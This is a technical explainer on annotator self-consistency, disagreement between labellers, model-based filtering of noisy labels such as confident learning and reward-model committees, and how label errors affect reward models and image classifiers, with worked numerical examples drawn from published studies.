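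A developer should look at self-agreement separately from agreement with others. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines the two into one reliability score with adjustable weights. A simple average can give a steady dissenter the same score as an erratic annotator who tends to side with the majority. If the dissenter matches their own answers 95% of the time and other people's 45% of the time, while the erratic annotator's rates are 75% and 65%, both score 70%.

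Developers can also test whether a different group would produce the same label. For *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, researchers randomly split each item's labels into two halves, which gave the same class more than 60% of the time. Agreement rises with the number of labellers. If opinion is split 60 to 40, two groups of five people reach the same majority 57% of the time, and two groups of 51 about 87% of the time. But the figures would be the same if each person chose afresh every time, with a 60% chance of picking the more common label, so a reproducible majority doesn't show that anyone holds a stable view.

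### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues use sixty years of behavioural research to explain why people's answers change. In 1964, Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost random answers, which suggested that many had no opinion. Later research found that people often form a preference only when asked. For example, they may choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

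Ghafouri and colleagues divide labellers' responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What produces it | Typical sign | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Very different ratings for the same trivial item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person judges by whatever stands out at the time | The rating changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
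| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the item or the scale | A high rating for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not fully formed | Similar ratings across times and wordings | Train on it and allow for differing views |

One proposal is to check whether a person's answers are consistent, using four tests. A developer can show the same item at another time, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the replies, or compare the person's answers to different items that involve the same value. Answers that change over time suggest the person has no real opinion (a non-attitude), while answers that change with the wording suggest the person formed an opinion while answering (a constructed preference).

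These tests miss labellers who consistently apply their own reading of the question. For example, one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Interviews can reveal such differences.

### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM (2024), people scored chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts rated by the same person by comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. They called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

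| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Many of these differences may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical replies, so in the other 71 people may simply have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. The 240 include about 106 cases in which people rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. The PRISM rate is also uncertain because an appendix gives 54.9% for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cut-off. The median person's rate of 56.4% fits that figure better.

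The clearest cases are 44 exact repeats in PRISM. In each, the same person gave very different scores to the same model's identical reply to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

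They called it a constructed preference when one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They called it an artefact when someone gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question.

All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or requests for writing or other work were. This pattern is partly a result of how the researchers categorized the cases, because they considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The 44 cases also don't show how common instability is, since the researchers selected only repeats that differed by at least 15 points.

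For the wording test, one researcher judged the two prompts to be equivalent in three of the seven PluriHarms pairs. People rated the prompts in these three pairs more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

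However, the average ratings of the two reactor requests also differed by 15 points. Many people seem to have thought one was more dangerous, so the requests may not have been equivalent. The app questions are better evidence of unstable judgements, because their average ratings were almost the same (48 and 49) even though some people rated the first higher and others the second.

### Removing the less consistent people

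Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what would happen to harm verdicts if a developer removed inconsistent labellers. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that difference, although the paper's abstract describes the full difference as the shift caused by filtering.

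This measure doesn't use repeated items, so a high value needn't mean that someone's views are unstable. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests, so someone who rates three privacy prompts 10, 50 and 90 may be distinguishing between them carefully. The scale also stops at 100, so strict people have less room to vary on a theme with mostly harmful prompts. This may explain part of the 13-point difference.

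To test the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five people for each prompt, using 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". They report that filtering flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure appears to add the results of two tests. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half, which makes 28, or 18.7%. Keeping only the more consistent people changed 11% of the verdicts, and dropping half of the people at random would probably also have flipped some close ones.

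A different verdict isn't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency improves a reward model, and they call this an open question.

### Whether inattention explains the changes

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. They add that the inconsistencies depend on content and wording, which random clicking wouldn't explain. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. The remaining 100 gave plainly harmful prompts an average rating of 92.0 and plainly harmless ones 6.6.

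Passing three checks is weak evidence that a rater paid attention throughout a task with 150 prompts. If a random rating falls within the required range one time in five, a rater who reads 70% of the prompts and rates the rest at random has about a 44% chance of passing all three.

The Goldman Sachs questions support Ghafouri and colleagues' reply better. People who rate at random should be inconsistent on easy questions too, but only 5% of the pairs of ratings for these questions were more than 30 points apart. Rating at random about 4% of the time would be enough to produce that figure, but it would produce only about 3% for the app questions, where the actual rate was 22%. The same people rated both sets of questions in the same session.

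Skimming is harder to rule out. Someone who glances at each prompt will still see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless, but may miss that two technical questions ask for the same thing. Skimming would be a more likely explanation if people spent less time on the prompts they rated inconsistently than on similar prompts they rated consistently.

### The case for keeping disagreement

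Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms seems to reflect lasting differences between people. Li and colleagues predicted ratings better when they adapted models to each person, which would be impossible if every rating were a random guess. Part of the improvement may come from people who use higher or lower numbers for every item. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal gave lower ones. These and other measured traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, so a developer can't infer someone's judgement from their demographic group.

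Automatically discarding items that raters disagree on is risky because it can remove many of the examples a developer is looking for. *DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harms to disabled people, using raters whose highest harm ratings reflected their own experience of disability. Two raters disagreed on 143 of 525 model responses, and a fifth rater judged 57 of those 143 harmful. About 67 of the 382 responses the two agreed on were also harmful, so dropping the disputed responses would have removed about 46% of the harmful ones. That figure depends on one person's decisions.

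Majority vote can also erase a minority's judgement even when the item stays in the dataset. Suppose a word insults a group that makes up 20% of labellers. Everyone in the group marks it as offensive, as do 10% of the others, for a total of 28%. If the developer asks five labellers at random, the majority will call the word inoffensive 86% of the time.

A developer can train a classifier on the share of people who chose each label instead of only the most common label. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019, records these shares for small photographs across ten classes. If 70% of people call a blurred photograph a cat and 30% call it a dog, a classifier trained on those shares has the lowest loss when it gives "cat" a probability of 70%. With the single label "cat", the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%, so training rewards certainty that the labellers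 didn't have. Harvey and colleagues cite this work among studies proposing that disagreement can help train models that cope better with noisy labels, and that such models may outperform those trained on cleaner data.

Distributional reward models apply a similar idea to text by predicting a spread of scores for each reply. Suppose everyone scores one reply 60, while half score another reply 30 and the other half score it 90. A reward model that predicts only the average would treat the replies alike, but a distributional one could show that people disagree about the second. Ghafouri and colleagues object that such methods assume people have real preferences. If the same people scored the second reply 30 one day and 90 the next, their indecision would look like disagreement between people in the model's predictions.

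### The case for a single standard

A chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it, and a 60 to 40 split among annotators doesn't settle which it should do. Three of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for each in the next stage of their work.

Coyne gives two arguments for letting the developer set the standard. The first is that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products respond to users, particularly in style. The second is that a company that sets the standard itself remains clearly responsible for any harm, whereas one that defers to its labellers has grounds for not interfering with their judgement.

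A developer who needs one standard for the product can still keep all the labels for each item and choose a threshold later. In the example of the insulting word, a rule that flags anything at least 25% of people find offensive would catch it, provided the developer asked enough people to estimate the share. The developer could also change the threshold without collecting new labels.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how each labeller would answer and lets the developer choose which people or groups decide the result, and in what proportions. The developer still sets the standard, but must state whose judgements the standard relies on.

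### Matching the filter to the labellers' role

Which labels a developer should remove depends on whether labellers extend its own judgement, supply evidence or have authority, the three roles Coyne distinguishes. Evidence about facts needs different treatment from evidence about public opinion. The examples below come from Coyne:

| Labellers' role | Example | What a 6–4 split means | Whom to remove | What to train on |
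|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | How excited a chatbot should sound | Some misjudged what the developer wants | People who often differ from the developer | One label |
| Give evidence about a fact | Whether a medicine's dose is right | Some are wrong | People without the necessary knowledge | One label, checked by an expert |
| Give evidence about public opinion | Whether words in popular songs are offensive | Opinion is divided | Only people who didn't do the task or don't belong to the population | The share for each answer |
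| Have authority | Whether to take a position on a political controversy | The vote was close | Only people who didn't do the task or weren't entitled to vote | The result of a voting rule set in advance |

Developers who want to learn the public's preferences sometimes remove outliers as if labellers were supposed to copy the developers' views. Coyne identifies this as one way minority preferences get lost. A company that removes dissenters also can't fairly claim that its labellers, rather than the company, decided how the model should behave.

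The labellers' role also determines what to do with unstable answers, meaning those that change when the same person is asked again. If labellers are applying the developer's standard or reporting a fact, the developer can drop these answers and ask someone else. In an opinion survey, it is better to count people who keep changing their minds as undecided, since deleting them makes the public look more certain than it is. Dropping answers is hardest to defend when labellers have the authority to decide the answer, just as elections count the votes of people who change their minds.

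### A decision procedure

Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from unclear instructions or from items that lack the information needed to label them, and dismissing workers would not fix either problem.

A developer can look for the cause of a split in this order:

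1. Before labelling starts, decide which role the labellers have for each question.
2. Build in repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats can expose someone who answers at random, but they are too few to rank careful people, because a self-agreement rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.
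3. When people split, read the item and the instructions. Repair or drop an item that lacks necessary information. If the instructions allow two answers, rewrite them and collect new labels.
4. Check the labellers' gold questions, working times and any signs of AI use. Set aside labels from people who aren't doing the work themselves.
5. Show the item again to the remaining people, with the replies in the opposite order. Reword some items as well, to test whether the answers depend on the phrasing.
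6. If many people change their answers, ask a narrower question or add a "no preference" option. If they still change, leave the item out of the reward model's training data or give it little weight. In an opinion survey, record those people as undecided.
7. If people keep their answers, follow the labellers' role: apply the developer's judgement, ask an expert, keep the shares or use the voting rule.

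Suppose two of the ten people who split six to four for A fail the clear-cut questions, one from each side. The developer asks the other eight again. Four choose A both times, two choose B both times and two switch. If the developer only wanted its own preferred tone, it can overrule all eight. If it is running an opinion survey, it should record four people for A, two for B and two undecided. If the labellers have authority and the agreed rule was a single majority vote, the first votes stand and A wins five to three.

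## Filtering a finished dataset with the help of models

Asking labellers again only works while they are still available. A developer who downloads a public dataset usually gets one label per item and can't contact whoever gave it. Paying new people to check every item could cost as much as collecting the labels. Developers therefore compare the labels with a model's predictions and treat the labels that conflict most strongly as possible errors.

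### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, presented a method for finding suspect class labels and released it as a free software package, Cleanlab. It has four steps:

1. Get a prediction for each item from a model that didn't train on that item. For example, the developer can split the data into ten parts, train on nine, predict the tenth and repeat this for every part. A model that had trained on an item might simply have memorised its label.
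2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on items with that label.
3. Count likely confusions. If a photograph has the label "dog" but its probability for "wolf" reaches the wolf threshold, count it as a wolf with the wrong label. If it reaches several thresholds, use the most probable of those classes. Then scale the counts to match the number of items with each label.
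4. Rank the suspects. The lower the probability the model gives an item's own label, the more suspicious that label is.

Suppose the threshold is 90% for dogs and 60% for wolves. A photograph labelled "dog" is a suspect if the model gives it a 65% probability of being a wolf. But a 70% probability of being a dog doesn't make a photograph labelled "wolf" a suspect, even though "dog" is the model's best guess, because the model usually gives dogs about 90%. The separate thresholds prevent a model's overconfidence about one class from producing many false suspects.

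If 720 of the 1,000 "dog" photographs reach the dog threshold and 80 count as likely wolves, the estimated error rate for that label is 80/800, or 10%. Applied to all 1,000 photographs, that rate gives 100 errors. If 380 of the 500 "wolf" photographs reach the wolf threshold and 20 count as likely dogs, the estimated rate is 20/400, or 5%, which gives 25 errors. The developer removes the 100 "dog" photographs and the 25 "wolf" photographs with the lowest probabilities for their own labels.

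This leaves only 475 of an estimated 575 wolves with the right label. To keep wolves from becoming too rare in training, Northcutt and colleagues would give each remaining wolf a weight of 575/475, or 1.21.

The method assumes that the chance of an error depends on an item's true class but not on the item itself. That is reasonable for some mistakes, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. But people mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. The assumption suits preference judgements even less. If the developer shuffles the two replies, the only classes are "A wins" and "B wins", and the chance of a mistake depends almost entirely on how hard the pair is to judge.

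Some suspected label errors come from the list of classes rather than the labels. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. ImageNet also has two classes for the same kind of swimsuit. Removing such images treats a flaw in the class list as a labelling mistake.

### What people found when they checked

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) applied confident learning to ten popular test sets, including image and text data, and had people check the labels the method flagged. It estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The true share could be higher because people didn't check the remaining labels. Removing or correcting the errors didn't change the ranking of models on these benchmarks.

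The items a model flags may also differ from those people find doubtful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the errors people recognised and those confident learning picked out.

Researchers use ImageNet's validation set to compare image classifiers, and have audited it several times. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists an estimate from earlier work that about 20% of the original validation labels were wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new labels, which they estimated removed more than half of the labelling mistakes, though some remained. Judged by the new labels, the best models of the time were already more accurate than the original labels. When such a model contradicts an original label, it is therefore reasonable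 to suspect that the label is wrong.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others took research to confirm. To show that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was really a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical, they traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

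An audit's error rate depends on what it counts as an error. A third of the images contained objects from several ImageNet classes. For example, "computer mouse" was a correct but incomplete label for an image of a desk that also held a keyboard and a phone. The team first asked people to identify every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked for tiny objects in the background. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

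The new labels raised measured accuracy by up to 1.2% for ordinary classifiers and by 5–6% for language models that can process images. Ordinary classifiers may have gained less because they had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes from its training labels and lost credit for repeating them. However, Volkov and colleagues showed model predictions to their annotators during labeling, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the new labels. Their scoring is also more lenient than the original test because it accepts any valid label for an image with several objects.

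### How models flag preference judgements

Developers use reward models to filter preference judgements in two main ways. They can check whether several reward models score the labeller's chosen reply higher, or they can measure the gap between one reward model's scores for the two replies.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight of the top-scoring models on RewardBench as a committee. They ran it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 2022, known as HH-RLHF, and counted how many of the eight gave the chosen reply the higher score:

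| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For almost 26% of pairs, at least five of the eight models contradicted the label. All eight contradicted the label for one pair in which a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The labeller had chosen the reply that suggested asking the dog and rejected the one that suggested a bed and toys.

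Filtering by margin instead removes the pairs with the smallest gap between the two scores. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on the full dataset and then computed for each pair

margin = |r(chosen) - r(rejected)|

The vertical bars take the absolute value, so the margin doesn't depend on which reply the labeller chose. The filter keeps a label even when the model contradicts it by a wide margin, and it may remove a correct label when the two replies have close scores. It therefore removes hard choices more than it removes mistakes.

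Lin and colleagues justify removing close pairs by calculating how much the training loss from one label differs from the loss that many labels would give. The difference is larger for close pairs, but their formula assumes that the label always goes to the more popular reply. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, about 40% of single labels will go to B. Over many similar pairs, these labels keep the reward model from overestimating the probability that a person prefers A. The filter removes close pairs whose labels could have had this effect.

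A developer can also give the prompt and both replies to a language model and ask it to judge them. Yeh and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, removing or flipping labels that didn't match its judgments. The model can follow written criteria, but the labels it flags still need checking. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study in which GPT-4o's answers differed from those of trained annotators on some difficult images. When the annotators looked again, they accepted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time. Replacing every disputed label with GPT-4o's would have introduced about as many mistakes as it removed.

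### Why a noise estimate is not an error rate

A label can conflict with a model's prediction without being wrong. If 75% of attentive people prefer one reply in every pair, a committee that always picks the popular reply will contradict 25% of their labels, even though every label is sincere. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its workers about 37% of the time, which makes the committee's 26% disagreement rate look less alarming, though the two figures come from different samples.

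Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. They could answer that both replies were good or both were bad, options the original labellers hadn't had. Among pairs where all eight reward models and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the conflicts to clear mistakes. The rest came from differences in taste or standards, or from pairs in which both replies were bad. The percentages are consistent with 21 mistakes among 33 such cases, which would mean that roughly half of the 40 labels opposed by every model were clear mistakes. This small sample doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset.

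*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives the highest noise estimates for public preference data. The estimates come from running Cleanlab on five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, whose labels come from votes on Reddit comments. It flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, in which people rated single replies, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated them, and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by people and AI.

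The format of the labels probably explains much of this contrast. Pan and colleagues modeled each reply separately, and their count of 321,600 items for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of pairs, so each reply seems to have become a separate item labeled "chosen" or "rejected". Those labels only make sense within a pair, since a good reply is labeled "rejected" if it was paired with a better one. For the three datasets with few suspects, they used scores for single replies, such as helpfulness or severity of harm, which a model can predict without seeing another reply.

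This format can produce high noise estimates even when every label is correct. Suppose each pair consists of two random replies and the better one is always chosen. A reply that is better than 70% of all others then has a 70% chance of being chosen. Even a model that predicts these chances perfectly can't tell which replies were paired with a better one, and confident learning would estimate that 17% of the labels are wrong. Replies to the same prompt are usually more alike than two random replies. If the chance of being chosen, judged from each reply alone, is spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the estimate rises to about 45%.

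Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore. For HH-RLHF, that would be 39% of the dataset, although the estimate can't show how many of those labels are wrong. They tested the method only on the three datasets with low estimates, after flipping some labels themselves. It worked better than ordinary training on the flipped labels, but this doesn't show how well it handles real labellers' mistakes.

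A developer can better estimate how many labels are wrong by having people check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged items, without showing them the original labels or the flags. The unflagged sample reveals mistakes that the model shares with the labellers. When the labels are preferences, the checkers also need a way to say that either choice is reasonable.

### Which correct labels go

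Even an accurate filter removes many correct labels when most labels are correct to begin with. Take 10,000 pairs of which 10% have the wrong label, and a filter that flags 80% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones:

| | Wrong labels | Right labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 1,350 | 2,150 |
| Left after deletion | 200 | 7,650 | 7,850 |

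The error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, but 63% of the deleted labels were right. Losing them matters more than losing a random sample of correct labels would, because the filter deletes the ones that the model would have predicted wrongly, and these may be the ones it could learn most from.

Suppose the model rates longer replies too highly, and the shorter reply is better in 3,000 of the 9,000 pairs with correct labels. The filter might flag 35% of these but only 5% of the other 6,000, which again makes 1,350. Removing the flagged pairs lowers the share of correct labels that favour the shorter reply from 33% to 25%. A reward model trained on the filtered data would learn a stronger preference for longer replies, even though the dataset has fewer mistakes. The same process can remove a minority's sincere judgements.

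Filtering is also circular when the judging model learned from similar labels. Testing each item with a model that didn't train on it, as confident learning does, stops the model from memorising that item's label, but doesn't help when the rest of the dataset contains the same mistake. If most sidewinders in a dataset have the label "horned viper", the model will learn to call them horned vipers, and the filter will flag the few correct labels as suspect.

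A model trained on other data avoids the mistakes specific to the dataset being filtered but introduces its own. Yeh and colleagues chose outside reward models partly for this reason. They note that such models are typically trained on datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. Labels that remain after filtering with several of these models may therefore match GPT-4's ratings more closely than the original labels did. Eight reward models trained on similar ratings also don't provide eight independent judgments.

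### Deleting, flipping, relabelling and down-weighting

Deleting is only one way to deal with the 2,150 suspects. The developer could also swap the chosen and rejected replies, ask people for new labels or keep the suspects at a lower weight. The earlier rule of thumb, that a label which is right with probability a is worth roughly (2a - 1)² of a perfect label, gives a way to compare these options:

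| What the developer does with the suspects | Pairs used | Wrong labels | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| Deletes them | 7,850 | 200 | 7,070 |
| Flips them | 10,000 | 1,550 | 4,760 |
| Gives them a weight of 0.27 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,210 |
| Has people relabel them with 90% accuracy | 10,000 | 415 | 8,410 |

Flipping does the most harm here because it corrects 800 labels but makes 1,350 correct ones wrong. It reduces errors only if more than half of the suspect labels are wrong. Labels that all eight reward models contradicted may meet that condition, since most of the people in Yeh and colleagues' small recheck also disagreed with them. Flipping is a poor choice for pairs in which both replies are bad, because neither order gives the reward model a good example to follow.

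Giving suspect examples less weight is slightly better than deleting them, because their labels are still right more often than wrong. It also lets unusual but correct labels keep some influence. A weight of 0.27 is best for these error rates, but a developer wouldn't know the rates without checking a sample.

Relabelling gives the best result but requires 2,150 new labels. The suspect examples are probably harder than average, so people may label them less accurately. If their accuracy on these is 80%, the dataset would be worth 7,640 perfect labels, still more than after deletion. The people who relabel shouldn't see the model's answer first, or they may adopt it. Yeh and colleagues suggest a cheaper method during collection, in which labellers recheck choices that conflict with every reward model and extra labellers look at pairs on which the reward models disagree.

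By the same calculation, deletion would make the dataset worth less than before if the filter still caught 80% of the wrong labels but flagged more than about 22% of the right ones. That limit assumes that every correct label is equally useful. If the unusual ones teach the model more than the rest, the limit is lower.

### Whether filtering improves the trained model

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project is the best-known case against filtering. Its attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers mark their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which choices should agree with the researchers' about 80% of the time. Labels below that level helped the reward model less than the others did, but removing them still made it less accurate. Leaving out labellers who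 agreed less with the researchers didn't help either.

These filters relied on people's confidence and agreement instead of a model's predictions. The project had also trained its labellers closely and dismissed the weakest, so it had fewer careless labels to remove. The team did keep only high-confidence labels in the validation set it used to choose between reward models, where unreliable labels do more harm than in training data.

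Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test of model-based filtering on HH-RLHF. They trained reward models on all the pairs, on those with the largest margins, and on random subsets of the same sizes. They then used each reward model to train a language model, and GPT-4 compared its replies with the preferred replies in the test data. The last row uses DPO:

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest margins |
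|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The figures are win rates, and the two subset columns show the best result among several subset sizes. The random subset is the fairest comparison because it had the same number of chances to benefit from luck. Keeping the examples with the largest margins gave win rates 6 to 11 percentage points higher than keeping a random subset. With about 512 test prompts, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Results were generally best when the developers kept 50–60% of the data, and tended to decline below that.

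However, the reward models were about as accurate at predicting people's choices on the test set with filtering as without it, so the result doesn't really contradict Stiennon and colleagues, who measured only reward-model accuracy. Filtering did increase the probability the reward models gave to the chosen reply, which reflects wider score gaps. Wider gaps can weaken the effect of the penalty for drifting in RLHF, so some of the gain may come from stronger training rather than better labels. The DPO result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but GPT-4 was the judge there too.

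On the same dataset, Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that all eight reward models opposed, removed the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three agreed with the label, and kept the rest. This flipped about 7% of the dataset and removed about 8%. A Llama 3 model trained on the result with DPO won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data, more than with any of the ten other cleaning methods they tried. The other methods included deleting or flipping every label that GPT-4o or a single reward model disagreed with.

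The 77% includes ties, so it overstates how often the new model was better. It also comes from only 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-4o was the judge, and the cleaning had probably shifted the labels towards the preferences of GPT models. Accuracy at predicting preferences also reportedly rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the test set. The cleaned version was easier because it had fewer disputed pairs and its labels agreed more with the reward models. Showing that the filter improved the model's ability to predict human preferences would have required testing both models on the same unaltered human labels.

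In the much larger Skywork-Reward-V2 project (2025), described earlier, adding checked preference pairs helped, while adding 12 million unchecked ones made little difference. People and language models did the checking together, so the gain doesn't show that a model could have done it alone, or that deleting suspect pairs was what helped. It also doesn't conflict with the OpenAI result, because Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons, and with so few, the reward model could still learn something from a doubtful label that it hadn't learned from the others.

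## What label errors do to the trained model

Some wrong labels get through any filter. Random errors weaken what a reward model learns from the correct labels, but the model learns systematic errors as if they were correct.

### Flipped labels and a preference for length

Suppose 80% of attentive people prefer A to B, but labellers accidentally click the wrong answer 20% of the time. A then gets 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the score gap that fits the labels, measured in log-odds, falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher than B, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

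Suppose that labellers make no slips but unknowingly add 0.5 to the score of whichever answer is longer. A longer answer that is worse by 0.3 should win 43% of comparisons. The bonus puts it ahead by 0.2, so it wins 1/(1 + exp(-0.2)), or 55%. With 100 labels, this share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the better answer might still win most comparisons by luck. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the worse answer is almost certain to win most comparisons.

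Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a formula for a model trained to the best balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty, raising one answer's score by Δr relative to another's multiplies the odds of the model producing it rather than the other by exp(Δr/λ). With λ at 0.1, a length bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the longer answer by 148. When random errors have shrunk the gaps between scores, a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty, but that also strengthens the effect of the length bonus.

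### Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

The best-known evidence that models tolerate random errors comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled images to sets of correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised over 90% of handwritten digits. With 10, another network classified over 85% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With five, a network's top five predictions on ImageNet included the right class over 70% of the time.

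These ratios are less extreme than they sound, because a random label for a digit is right one time in ten. With 100 random labels for every correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels name the right digit and about 10 name each wrong digit. The right digit is still the most common label, and the random labels roughly cancel out.

Rolnick and colleagues also added wrong labels without removing any correct ones. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each (22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in total). When a developer has a fixed budget, every wrong label takes the place of a correct one, and the researchers found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones.

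Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a related result for label errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided that the error rate is below (K - 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for a choice between two replies. The proof doesn't establish how much data a developer would need when the error rate is near the limit.

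Human errors are less evenly spread. Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels skewed towards easily confused digits, and the network still worked as long as the right digit remained the most common label. But in their experiments, the chance of an error never depended on the individual image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for the CIFAR training images and found that people's errors depend on what an image looks like. Training methods also performed very differently on human errors and artificial ones.

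*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) examined a set of human labels, 17–18% of which were wrong. When people chose the wrong class, it tended to be the one whose images looked most similar. The network relied more on memorising individual examples to fit these errors than to fit artificial ones. If most people mistake a certain kind of blurred cat for a dog, "dog" becomes the most common label for such images, and adding more labels from similar people won't correct the classifier.

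### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In 2024, Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models. They flipped a share of the labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models based on language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

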